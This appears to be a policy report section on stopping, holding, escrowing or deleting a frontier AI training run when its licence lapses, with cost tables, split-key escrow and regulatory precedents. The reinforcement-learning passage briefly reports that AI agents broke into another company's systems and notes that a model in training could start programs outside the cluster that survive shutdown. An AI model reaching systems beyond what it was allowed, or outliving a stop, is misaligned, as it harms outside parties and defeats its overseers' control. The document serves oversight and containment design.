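2. No restarts. The operator blocks new training jobs, and the developer turns off automatic recovery. Otherwise the software may treat the stop as a fault and start the job again. The 504-chip cluster did so after about 10 minutes.
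3. Final checkpoint. The developer's software finishes the current step, writes a complete checkpoint to permanent storage and checks that the copy is readable.
4. End of the job. The developer shuts the job down, or the operator ends it at the deadline.
5. Power-down. The operator reduces the electrical load in stages.
6. Freeze. The operator makes the storage read-only, blocks all transfers out of the cluster and keeps its logs, including the time of the last training activity.

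The operator needs the developer's help to identify the job and write the final checkpoint. It can signal the machines to shut down, but only the developer's code can respond by saving. The operator can do the rest alone, including blocking most external network traffic from the start, because pretraining needs little of it. If the developer refuses to help, the operator can still end the job at the deadline. The developer would then have its last regular checkpoint, so it would gain nothing by refusing.

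Developers can easily neglect to check that they have a usable copy of the latest checkpoint. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* describes how Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane trained an earlier Tamil language model on eight rented chips in 2026. The machine shut itself down before they had copied off the final checkpoint, so they had to redo the last 4,221 steps. They had also spent about three weeks on failed attempts at the run, partly because jobs would not resume from their checkpoints. A developer that had never tested a restart might discover such a fault only when its licence was reinstated.

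### What a sudden stop does to the power grid

Electricity supply must match demand at every moment. If demand falls faster than generators can reduce their output, voltage and frequency rise and can damage equipment. When the whole Llama 3 job started or stopped, power use changed by tens of megawatts at once, which Meta described as stretching the limits of the grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts AI training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, with 2-gigawatt sites already partly in operation.

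The first sudden loss of data-centre load at grid scale that regulators documented was in Northern Virginia in July 2024, according to *From Barrier to Bridge*. After a fault on a high-voltage line, about 1.5 gigawatts of demand disappeared within seconds. The load was spread over 25 to 30 substations, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). The Texas grid operator has found that losing 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts of data-centre load at once could destabilise the entire state grid and set off cascading blackouts, according to *EasyRider* (2026).

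The two cases show how large a sudden drop in load has to be before it threatens a region, though neither involved switching off a training run. Data centres move to backup power when they detect a disturbance on the grid, and *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) warns that this can itself cause a large, sudden drop in load. *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads* (2025) describes the effect of AI data centres' rapid load changes on grid stability as largely underexplored.

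A single run of 100,000 chips would fall well short of that. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) gives an initial limit of 960 watts per chip, so the chips alone would draw 96 megawatts, about 6 per cent of the load lost in Virginia. Roughly two million such chips would have to stop together to reach the lower Texas figure. This could happen if an issuer revoked several licences at once, or if an operator lost its own permit and shut down a whole campus. An issuer planning to stop many runs should therefore stagger the deadlines.

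When a single run stops, the operator mainly needs to avoid an abrupt drop in power use. A utility may limit how much a data centre's load can change per second, as a share of its contracted capacity. If every rack stays within that limit, so does the whole cluster, according to *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026). On the 100-megawatt-scale cluster, engineers removed the power swings that training caused by running meaningless calculations whenever it paused. An operator could start such calculations as the job ended and reduce them over several minutes, so protecting the grid can justify a delay of minutes but not a grace period of days. The operator would need to record these calculations, because an inspector watching the power meter would see the chips still drawing power after the deadline.

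### The cost of stopping an example run

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour for a 100-day run and saves a checkpoint every hour. That price is within the range Epoch AI assumes, but public list prices can be much higher. *Checkmate* values the computing Meta lost to failures at up to $15 million at Google Cloud's 2025 prices, which works out at about $8.70 per chip-hour. At that price, every amount below would be about 3.5 times as large.

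| Event | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One day of training | 100,000 chips × 24 hours × $2.50 | $6 million |
| The whole run | 100 days | $600 million |
| Abrupt cut, hourly checkpoints | 30 minutes of lost work on average | $125,000 |
| Abrupt cut, checkpoints every 33 minutes | About 17 minutes of lost work | About $70,000 |
| Restart | 10 minutes | About $42,000 |
| 14-day grace period | 14% of the planned compute | $84 million |
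| 30-day hold with idle chips | 30 days | $180 million |
| Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, idle chips | 45 days | $270 million |
| Provisional and final order, idle chips | 135 days | $810 million |

With hourly checkpoints, an abrupt cut would lose about 0.02 per cent of the cost of the run. Even with a checkpoint every three hours, the average loss would be $375,000. A 30-day hold would cost 1,440 times as much as an abrupt cut with hourly checkpoints. Whether the stop is immediate or clean therefore matters much less financially than whether training continues or has to wait.

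A hold costs less if the chips do other work in the meantime. The developer may be able to run experiments on them, or the operator may find another customer. The difficulty is that the job needs all its chips back at once when the hold ends. Who should pay for idle chips depends on the cause of the lapse and the contract. The table doesn't include the time the developer would lose. Rivals would continue training, so the unfinished model would become less competitive with each month of waiting.

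### Continue, stop or hold

The main reason to stop at once is that the model keeps learning during a grace period. At the chip speed implied by Heim and colleagues' estimate, the example run would use nearly 1.9 × 10^26 operations. A 14-day grace period would use about 2.6 × 10^25, which alone would exceed ControlAI's threshold for a training licence.

A 14-day grace period would also give the developer a reason to skip safety tests and get as much capability as it can out of the remaining time. The developer might also bring forward the closing stages of training. In the Llama 3 run, Meta trained on long documents towards the end, then gradually reduced the size of each update to the model to zero and averaged several checkpoints to produce the final model. A developer that rushed through similar steps could turn an interrupted run into a usable model, which the issuer may have been trying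 to prevent.

The argument for letting training continue is that stopping it by mistake is expensive. An issuer may act on a faulty test, a clerk may enter the wrong date, or an operator may stop the wrong job. In the example, each day of a mistaken stop would cost $6 million, and a developer that won its appeal after 45 days would still have lost that time. If most lapses are administrative, a rule that always stops training would cost a lot and improve safety little.

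Stopping for a day costs $6 million, and the FRONTIER Act counts $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. By a rough calculation, stopping is therefore worth it if another day of training would raise the probability of such damage by more than 0.6 percentage points. For $100 billion in damage, the threshold would be 0.006 points. Nobody can estimate these probabilities so precisely, but when a licence lapses after a worrying test result, the added risk could easily exceed such a threshold, whereas a missed filing date gives no new information about the model.

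A clean stop followed by a hold avoids the main problems of both alternatives. Training stops, the developer cannot rush to finish it, and the issuer can reverse a mistake without losing training progress. The developer can also use the hold to test the checkpoint, which needs far fewer chips than training and may settle the issuer's concern.

The hold has two weaknesses. The checkpoint remains a working model, so a hold protects the public only if nobody can misuse the copy. A long hold also becomes a revocation in practice. In the example, the idle chips would have cost as much as the whole run after 100 days. A hold therefore needs a deadline for the issuer's decision and a right to appeal before the developer gives up the chips.

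### When a grace period is defensible

Only the issuer or the law can grant a grace period, and the argument for one depends mainly on whether the reason the licence ended is evidence that the run is dangerous.

A grace period is easiest to defend when the developer applied for renewal in time and the issuer is late. The issuer has already approved the run, and stopping it would cost the developer $6 million for each day of delay. Training could continue until the issuer decides, as long as it stays within the old licence's computing limit. Without that limit, a developer could use a slow renewal to train a larger model than the issuer had approved. The grace period should end if a checkpoint performs far better than the developer predicted, because the lapse would no longer be purely administrative.

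If the developer never applied, the operator should stop the run cleanly and hold the checkpoint. An automatic 14-day grace period would move the real deadline back by 14 days. A developer that forgot to apply would lose $6 million a day until the issuer accepted an application, a far stronger incentive than the $10,000 a day that the FRONTIER Act would charge for a missing registration. An extension of a day or two may be reasonable for a developer that files immediately. The operator can prevent most of these lapses by sending a reminder weeks before the end date.

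For a suspension over a late report, 14 days to correct the fault would be proportionate, since the alternative is up to $84 million in idle chips. If the developer missed a safety audit or a security inspection, the issuer could justify a few days at most, because it would not know whether the run was still safe.

When the issuer has evidence that the model or the run is dangerous, the operator should allow no grace period and complete a clean stop within about an hour. If the developer does not cooperate or tries to move the checkpoint elsewhere, the operator should cut the job off immediately, which would cost about $125,000 on average in the example.

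A politically motivated withdrawal is harder to handle because the operator cannot verify the motive. If the order is lawful, the operator can only act on the grounds the issuer gives. If the notice cites no danger, stopping at once brings no safety benefit, and the developer has a strong case for time to appeal. If the notice cites danger, the operator should stop the run and hold the checkpoint, even though the claim may be false. The developer would keep the model if it won the appeal, but idle chips would cost it $180 million a month during the delay. A government could therefore use the threat of a hold as leverage even if it always lost in court.

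### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the model cannot affect anything outside the job, but in reinforcement learning it may already be running code, searching the web or operating other software as it attempts its tasks. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that agents can reach other people's systems. A grace period for a reinforcement learning run would give the model more time to act as well as to learn.

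In a clean stop, the operator should therefore first cut the model's connections to everything outside the cluster, then let the developer save the checkpoint, and then end the job. If it cannot cut the connections quickly, an immediate stop is better, because saving half an hour of training does not justify keeping the model online for an hour.

A checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run restores the model and the optimiser, but not the programs, websites and accounts that the model was using. Losing half-finished tasks is a minor problem, since the job can repeat them. A program that the model started on an outside server is more serious, because it would keep running after the operator switched off the cluster. The developer would have to provide a list of the outside systems the model could reach and cancel the model's passwords and access keys. The operator cannot do this alone because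 it does not see inside the job.

A grace period for a reinforcement learning run should end on a fixed date, because such training has no set end point and the number of operations is a poor guide to how much the model will change in 14 days. Much of the computing only generates attempts at tasks and doesn't update the model. The developer should have to test the model at intervals during that period. A grace period would be easier to defend for a run in which the model works only inside a sealed environment.

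The stop order must also define what has to stop. In a reinforcement learning run, a developer could stop adjusting the weights but keep the model running, collect thousands of its attempts at the training tasks, and train on them as soon as the issuer reinstated the licence. To the operator, this would look much like serving ordinary customers. During a hold on such a run, the operator should therefore withdraw all the chips from the job except a small number for testing that the issuer has approved.

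## Keeping, escrowing or deleting the partly trained model

After a clean stop, the operator can rent out the idle chips, but the checkpoint contains everything the developer has paid for so far. In the example run of 100,000 chips, a checkpoint from day 50 represents $300 million of computing. It is also much easier to move than the chips because it is data. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that owners can withhold physical goods such as chips from others, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share.

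The checkpoint of a partly trained model is fairly small. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. If the optimiser state takes six times as much space as the weights, a complete checkpoint is about seven terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive and would take about an hour and a half to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. If an operator stops a run without preventing the checkpoint from being moved, training may therefore continue elsewhere.

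A checkpoint moved to another operator is more useful the further the run had got. A developer that moved one on day 10 of a 100-day run would still need 90 per cent of the planned computing, which is hard to hide. A developer that moved one on day 95 could finish the run in 50 days with 10,000 chips.

Whoever keeps the checkpoint, the developer should first list every copy, including backups and copies on the training machines' disks. It should also record a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which concerns removing training data from a finished model, hashes the optimiser state as well as the weights. With a hash of the whole file, a custodian can later show that it returned exactly what it received.

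### The developer keeps it

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep the checkpoint in its own systems and promise not to train it further or use it. If the developer keeps that promise, the issuer can still impose stricter terms later. But the issuer cannot easily check whether the developer is keeping the promise.

*The Closing Window* notes that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. It argues that if a developer has created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for weights leaving its systems, and that even this may not be enough. Leaving the weights with the developer is therefore a poor choice when the licence was revoked for safety reasons, but a reasonable one when a renewal is late or a report is missing.

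The weights could be stolen even if the developer is honest. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind explains that many people have access to a model's weights during training because many teams work on it. It recommends limiting access to people who need it, for only as long as they do. Almost nobody needs access during a hold, so the developer can withdraw nearly all of it on the first day. Google DeepMind considers the weights after training the most likely immediate target, which suggests that a checkpoint becomes more attractive to thieves as the run nears its end.

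*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets stricter rules. It requires weights to stay in isolated networks, each inside a single facility, and limits how much data can leave them. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media, so a developer that followed the standard could not quietly send seven terabytes to another data centre.

### The operator freezes it in place

At the end of a clean stop, the operator makes storage read-only and blocks transfers. The developer then cannot resume training from the operator's copy of the model or delete it, which matters if investigators will want to examine that copy. The operator can undo these restrictions in minutes.

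A freeze covers only the copies in that operator's storage. The operator can confirm that the files have not changed, but it cannot tell whether they are a complete or damaged checkpoint. The operator may not be neutral, so the issuer should also require access logs that someone outside the operator can inspect.

Cloud contracts normally require the operator to keep customers' data confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and the lapse of a training licence does not by itself end that duty. The operator can report when the job stopped, how many chip-hours it used, and the location and hashes of the files. It should not open the checkpoint, test it or hand it to the issuer without a separate legal order. The contract for a licensed run should authorise both the freeze and this report, since otherwise the developer could claim that the operator had locked it out of its own property.

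A confidentiality clause would not stop a host state from seizing the drives that hold the checkpoint or ordering the operator to copy it. The operator's home country may have a claim too. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, can require American providers to produce customer data they control, even if they store it abroad.

Encryption is the best protection against seizure. If the developer encrypts the final checkpoint while saving it, and the operator never has the key, a state that seizes the drives can't read the files. The operator must also wipe the memory and local disks of the training machines, where unencrypted copies may remain. None of this helps if the state arrives while the job is running, because the weights are then normally unencrypted in the chips' memory.

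### An escrow agent holds it

Software escrow is an established practice. A business that depends on a supplier's program may ask the supplier to deposit the source code with a neutral agent. The contract lists the conditions for release, typically that the supplier has gone bankrupt, closed down or stopped maintaining the program. When the customer claims that a condition has been met, the agent usually tells the supplier, which has a set time to object. Any dispute goes to arbitration or court. Agents also offer to test whether the deposited code is complete and produces a working program.

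A checkpoint escrow could copy most of the terms of a software escrow, but not the bankruptcy clause. Releasing an accounting program's source code to a stranded customer does no harm, but a bankrupt developer's creditors should not receive a model that the issuer considers dangerous. It would be reasonable to return the checkpoint to the developer if the issuer reinstates the licence, a court or appeal body overturns the revocation, or the issuer misses its deadline for a decision. The agreement should treat access for safety testing separately, since testers do not need to take the model away.

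The agent would also have to test the deposit, because a developer could hand over an old or damaged file and keep the real one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method that would work here, in which inspectors rerun a short section of the recorded training in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the resulting weights with the recorded ones. To prevent leaks, the facility would limit how much information can leave and employ on-site staff with little outside contact. The paper estimates that this would take one to six years to develop. It also warns that different training records might reproduce the same weights, but this matters less for escrow, where the agent mainly needs to know that the checkpoint works.

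### How a two-of-three key works

In escrow, the encrypted checkpoint can stay on the operator's drives while three parties, such as the developer, the licence issuer and a neutral body, each hold a share of the key. The key could be split so that any two of them together can open the file.

The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the key is 20 and the randomly chosen slope is 7, the line starts at 20 and rises by 7 at each step, so the developer receives 27, the issuer 34 and the neutral body 41. Any two of them can recover the key. The developer and the issuer subtract their shares to find the slope, 7, then subtract it from 27 to get 20. The issuer and the neutral body find the slope the same way and subtract it twice from 34. The developer and the neutral body are two steps apart, so they halve the difference of 14 to find the slope, then subtract it from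 27. One party alone cannot find the line, because any number of lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

Each pair has a different use:

- The developer and the issuer release the checkpoint when the licence is back in force.
- The developer and the neutral body release it when the issuer has lost an appeal or missed its deadline and still refuses.
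- The issuer and the neutral body open it for a safety test or an investigation that the developer opposes.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| One party refuses to cooperate | The other two can still open the file |
| One party loses its share | The other two can recover the key and issue new shares |
| A hacker steals one share | The file stays closed, and the parties should replace all three shares |
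| A state coerces one party | The file stays closed unless the state can also reach a second party |
| Two parties collude, or one state controls both | They can open the file without the third |
| Two parties lose their shares | Nobody can ever open the file |

The parties can replace the shares without rebuilding the key. Subtracting 3, 6 and 9 from their shares lowers the slope from 7 to 4 and gives new shares of 24, 28 and 32, which still produce the key, 20. A thief who stole the developer's old share, 27, and later obtained the issuer's new share, 28, would calculate the wrong key, 26.

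The choice of parties matters more than the mathematics. If the developer and the issuer are both American, the US government may be able to compel both, in which case the neutral body's share protects nobody. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines the same problem for escrowed records that link an AI agent to the person behind it. It concludes that escrow works well when private companies are the main threat, but concentrates the power people fear when the state is the threat. The paper advises against escrow if courts cannot restrain the escrow authority. It also argues that an authority in one country should not act on another country's request without due process of its own. For an international licence, the neutral body should therefore be outside both the host state and the developer's home state, and bound by that rule.

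Escrow is also weak at the moment of release, because once two parties combine their shares, either could copy the complete key. For a safety test, they can avoid this by combining the shares inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of such a test. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, placed a model from Anthropic and a set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute in one enclave. The institute did not see the weights and Anthropic did not see the questions. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The system would still have to be scaled up to handle the largest frontier models, but the trial suggests that a government could study a held model without taking possession of it.

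Other designs require every party's consent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes ways to divide each of a model's parameters into shares, or to encrypt the model so that reading its results takes every party's key. With three parties, including the issuer, any one could block a lawful release forever, so the issuer could win every dispute by doing nothing. Requiring only two of the three to consent would remove that veto.

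The parties could also split the weights, each holding a different part. Martic, Leike and colleagues measured how much training it takes to restore a model's performance when part of it is missing (*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, 2018). The difficulty depended less on how many parameters were missing than on their type and location, and reinforcement learning models were harder to repair. The researchers suggest that splitting might be feasible where training is very expensive. But a developer would still have the training data and most of the skills needed to rebuild its missing part, so encrypting the whole checkpoint is safer.

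All these schemes restrain the developer only if it has given up its other copies. Escrow therefore depends on deletion elsewhere.

### What deletion can and cannot prove

The operator can delete a seven-terabyte checkpoint without overwriting it by destroying the encryption key, which leaves the files in place but unreadable. This is called cryptographic erasure. The current US guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in final form in September 2025. It leaves the details of nearly all other erasure techniques to outside standards but expands the guidance on cryptographic erasure.

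The July 2025 draft of the same guidance, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), explains cryptographic erasure in detail. This method usually takes a fraction of a second, and it may be the only workable option for cloud storage because customers have no access to the physical drives. Google Cloud has relied entirely on cryptographic erasure to clear its storage media since November 2025, according to Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage*.

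The draft requires that the data was encrypted before anybody stored it, that the organisation knows where the keys are, and that it destroys every copy of them. Encrypting a checkpoint after the lapse and then destroying the key is therefore not enough, because unencrypted traces may remain on the drives. A developer should encrypt its checkpoints from the first day of the run, with a key used for nothing else, so that erasing them does not affect other customers' files on the same drives.

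Chandramouli and Hibbard also warn against relying on this method when keys have been backed up or placed in escrow, unless the organisation is highly confident about how others stored and managed them. The final guidance clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable. In a two-of-three scheme, destroying one share does not erase the model, because the other two can still open the file. Erasure requires that two parties destroy their shares and that nobody has kept the complete key from an earlier release. Any two parties can therefore delete the model as well as open it, so the agreement should forbid them to delete it before a final decision.

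An operator can attest, with its logs as support, that it destroyed the keys and files it controlled, but it cannot show that no other copy exists. *The Closing Window* calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training creates many copies across many chips, and even tamper-proof logs might not reveal weights extracted by measuring the hardware's physical signals. A state that had deleted every copy might still be unable to convince its rivals.

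*Unlearning at Scale* reaches a similar conclusion about training data. Removing the data from one store does not show that it is gone from backups, caches and checkpoints, so a deletion certificate is best read as evidence that somebody followed a procedure.

### Companies that had to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. This was a change of policy from its children's privacy case against Google and YouTube, in which the FTC let the companies keep algorithms trained on the disputed data, according to the law firm Weil (2021).

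The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used data from Facebook users, 10 days from the order taking effect to destroy any algorithms or equations derived from that data. The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the information. But it had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute. An order to a company that has stopped functioning may achieve nothing, which is another reason to place copies with a custodian beforehand.

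The best-documented case is Everalbum, which made a photo app and developed facial recognition technology. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to destroy every model developed in whole or in part with its users' biometric data, and to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company, which had since been renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion in January 2022.

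Later orders extended the practice. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete models built on children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggests such deletion may become a standard penalty even where the models are not the real issue. A licensing regime should not require deletion for paperwork breaches.

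The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its shops, also covered copies held by others. Rite Aid had 45 days to destroy its models and the images they were derived from. Within 60 days it had to identify every third party, apart from government bodies, that had received them, tell each one to delete them and demand written confirmation. A licence issuer could use the same clause for checkpoints stored with other cloud operators.

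These orders also bind anyone who knows of the order and acts "in active concert or participation" with the company. The FRONTIER Act uses similar wording. A cloud operator that knowingly kept a copy of the model for a customer under such an order could therefore face legal risk itself.

Most of the evidence that the models are gone comes from the companies themselves. In April 2026 the AI company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted three million photos from the dating site OkCupid, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models trained on them. It did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether licensed copies or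 derived models still exist elsewhere. A missed copy of a facial recognition model is a privacy problem, but a sworn statement is a weak safeguard when the model could help somebody make a weapon.

### When to delete

The case for deletion is that a stored model remains a danger for as long as it exists, because somebody may steal it or the developer may secretly resume training. ControlAI would make deletion one of its regulator's sanctions. Deletion protects much better against theft than against secret resumption, because thieves look for known copies, whereas a developer that planned to cheat would keep a hidden copy and deny having it. Split-key escrow already leaves a thief with unreadable files unless two parties fail. Deletion adds protection against that double failure and against a later government that decides to use the model.

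The main argument for keeping the checkpoint is that the revocation may be a mistake. If the day-50 checkpoint in the example were deleted and a court later overturned the decision, repeating the work would take 50 days and $300 million in computing. If the chance of a reversal were one in ten, the expected loss would be $30 million. For a feared incident that would cause $100 billion in damage, deletion would be worth that loss if it made the incident more than 0.03 percentage points less likely than escrow would. Nobody can measure such a difference, but the expected loss depends on the chance of a successful appeal and falls to almost nothing once no appeal remains.

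The checkpoint is also evidence. If the issuer revoked the licence because of a dangerous test result, nobody can repeat the test without the model. Deleting it early would deprive both the developer and the issuer of their best evidence. Researchers may also want to find out why a model became dangerous sooner than predicted, and they can do this in an enclave.

The best course during an appeal is therefore to destroy every copy but one and keep that one encrypted under split keys. This gives thieves fewer targets and keeps the revocation reversible. Deleting the last copy before the appeal ends is justifiable if its protection has failed, for instance if hackers have taken one key share and the parties cannot agree on replacements. The licence should specify who can order this deletion, because an operator that erased the model without such an order could face a claim for the whole $300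 million.

After a final revocation, the issuer can set a deadline for deletion and require sworn inventories from the developer and every operator. The Everalbum order shows how to handle evidence that investigators still need. It let the company keep material that a court or government agency required, but the company had to declare what it had kept and why, delete it within 30 days of the requirement ending, and swear that it had done so.

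## How other licensed industries handle a permit that ends mid-activity

Nuclear reactors, drug trials, trade contracts and aircraft can all lose their authorisation while in operation or under way, and each field has rules for what happens next. Some rules let the holder finish, some allow time for an orderly shutdown, and others permit only the steps needed to reach a safe state. These rules are useful precedents for a training licence, but a model in training may become more dangerous every day, unlike a reactor or a cargo.

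### Timely renewal and notice in US law

The Administrative Procedure Act sets the basic rules for decisions by US federal agencies. Section 558(c) protects licence holders against late decisions and sudden withdrawals (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*).

If a holder has made a "timely and sufficient application" for renewal, a licence for "an activity of a continuing nature" does not expire until the agency has finally decided, so the holder can carry on under the old licence. The agency must decide within a reasonable time, but the section sets no fixed deadline.

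Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing what facts or conduct might justify doing so. It must also give the holder a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the breach was wilful or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

For a training run, these rules would protect a developer when a renewal decision was late or the licence was suspended over a missed report. They would not delay a stop when the model looked dangerous. They would protect a developer least when a government withdrew the licence for political reasons, because it could claim that the public interest required immediate action.

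The protection belongs only to the licence holder. In a case published by FindLaw, a man named Kay applied to take over other people's licences before they expired, and argued that his pending applications kept them in force. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument as contrary to the Act's plain text. A developer that buys another's unfinished run should therefore not assume that a pending transfer application will keep the licence in force.

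Section 558(c) might not apply to a training licence. It binds US federal agencies, not international issuers, and a court might decide that a 100-day run with a planned end is not an "activity of a continuing nature". A licensing law or treaty should therefore contain its own renewal rule.

### Reactors that ran past their licence dates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies section 558(c) through a regulation that sets a filing deadline for each type of licence. A power reactor's owner must apply at least five years before the licence ends, according to eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*. Some other facilities must apply at least two years or 12 months ahead, and the default is 30 days. If the owner files a sufficient application in time, the reactor may keep running until the NRC decides.

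Power reactors also had a 30-day deadline until the early 1990s. The NRC concluded that this was too short because it expected the technical review to take about two years and a hearing to add a year or more. It proposed three years and settled on five, partly to match the deadline for owners to submit plans for closing the plant. The NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company; Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2023) recounts this history.

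Indian Point, a plant north of New York City, shows how long the interim can last. Its owner, Entergy, applied in April 2007 to renew the licences of two reactors, due to end in September 2013 and December 2015. NRC staff usually needed about 22 months to decide, or longer with a hearing, according to Kearney's *Indian Point 3 Timely Renewal* (2015). But the NRC stopped issuing renewals while it rewrote its rule on storing spent fuel, and could not resume until October 2014, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. In a call with Entergy, NRC staff had predicted that Unit 2 would run without a renewed licence for "one year or more".

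Indian Point Unit 2 ran for almost five years after its licence expired. The plant's renewals came in September 2018, more than 11 years after Entergy applied, according to NRC (2018). By then Entergy had agreed with New York State and an environmental group to close the plant early, and had asked for a shorter licence term.

The NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (2013), a letter written 40 days before the licence's end date, listed the conditions Entergy had to meet before the interim period began. Entergy had to confirm that it had carried out the renewal commitments due by the end date, and to update the plant's safety report. The letter also stated exactly when timely renewal would begin. A cloud operator would need a similar letter, because a licence that continues by operation of law still shows the old end date.

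Diablo Canyon in California is an example of a late renewal application. Its owner, PG&E, applied in 2009, then withdrew the application in 2018 and prepared to close the plant. In 2022 the state legislature acted to keep it open because it feared electricity shortages, but by then less than five years remained on both licences. The NRC refused to revive the withdrawn application. In March 2023 it instead granted a one-time exemption that would keep the old licences in force until it reached a decision, provided PG&E filed an acceptable application by the end of that year. S&P Global (2023) reported that analysts had thought it more than likely that at least one reactor would have to shut in November 2024 without the exemption.

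In November 2023, PG&E applied to renew the licences for two reactors, and NRC staff accepted the application as sufficient for review. The licences were due to end in November 2024 and August 2025, but the NRC did not renew them until April 2026 (NRC, 2026). By then, one reactor had run for 17 months past its licence's original end date and the other for seven.

Under another nuclear rule, if a court or appeal body cancels a renewal, the old licence comes back into force unless its term has ended and the owner applied for renewal late, according to the eCFR. A similar rule for training licences would spare an operator from having to stop a run because of a fault in the renewal decision.

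### Drug trials and the patients already enrolled

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial with a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains that no new patients may join and that those already enrolled are expected to come off the drug, unless the agency permits them to continue for their safety. A company under a full hold therefore cannot keep treating patients just to finish the trial.

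Before putting a clinical trial on hold, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It can order the hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to review the response, and the trial may not resume until the agency allows it.

In February 2026 the FDA put a partial hold on a cancer trial run by the drug company MacroGenics. Four patients had suffered severe side effects, one of them fatal. MacroGenics (2026) announced that it could not enrol new patients but that current participants could continue to receive the drug. Forty-four days later the company reported that the FDA had lifted the hold and that enrolment would resume under a revised protocol with added measures against blood and heart damage.

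A full hold is much harsher. After one patient's liver failure, RAPT Therapeutics had to stop dosing everyone in two trials with about 350 participants, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA places clinical holds on 2 drug studies*. The company did not know the cause and had seen no liver damage in anyone else.

An issuer could copy the partial hold. For example, if it worried that a model undergoing reinforcement learning could reach outside systems, it could ban those connections and let training continue in a sealed environment.

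In 2025 the FDA placed a hold on two Intellia Therapeutics gene therapy trials after a patient had a severe liver reaction. The trials' protocol had already listed the events that would pause them, and the reaction met those criteria, according to AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025). A training licence could likewise list the test results that would stop the run, so that the developer and the issuer would not have to argue about the threshold in an emergency. Intellia estimated that 450 patients had already received the gene-editing therapy. A hold could not undo those treatments, just as stopping a run does not remove what the model has learned.

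### Winding down under sanctions

When the US government bans business with a company or country, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) often issues a temporary licence to wind down existing dealings. After sanctioning the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil on 22 October 2025, OFAC gave their business partners until 21 November to wind down. They could do only what was "ordinarily incident and necessary to the wind down" of a transaction, and had to pay any money owed to the two companies into blocked accounts (OFAC, *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations*, 2026).

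A wind-down licence lets the holder close down in an orderly way but not continue as before. When the United States extended its Iran sanctions to more industries in January 2020, it allowed 90 days for winding down, but new deals made during that period were not covered and could themselves lead to sanctions (Orrick, 2020). Jones Day's *OFAC Issues Guidance Regarding Wind Down of Business Activities Involving Iran* (2016) describes guidance under which companies could be punished for delivering goods after sanctions returned, even if they had signed the contract earlier, unless the delivery was necessary for winding down. OFAC (2018) also warned that it would generally refuse requests to collect payment for work outside the wind-down terms.

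By this standard, a developer could write and secure a final checkpoint and close its accounts after a revocation, but another day of training would count as new business.

A 2018 licence for certain Russian companies covered "maintenance or wind down", which OFAC said generally included transactions to keep operations going, such as paying salaries and pensions. If a training licence allowed "maintenance" after a revocation, a developer could argue that its run was an existing operation and should continue. To avoid this, the issuer should list the permitted tasks: saving, copying to the custodian, cooling, security and testing.

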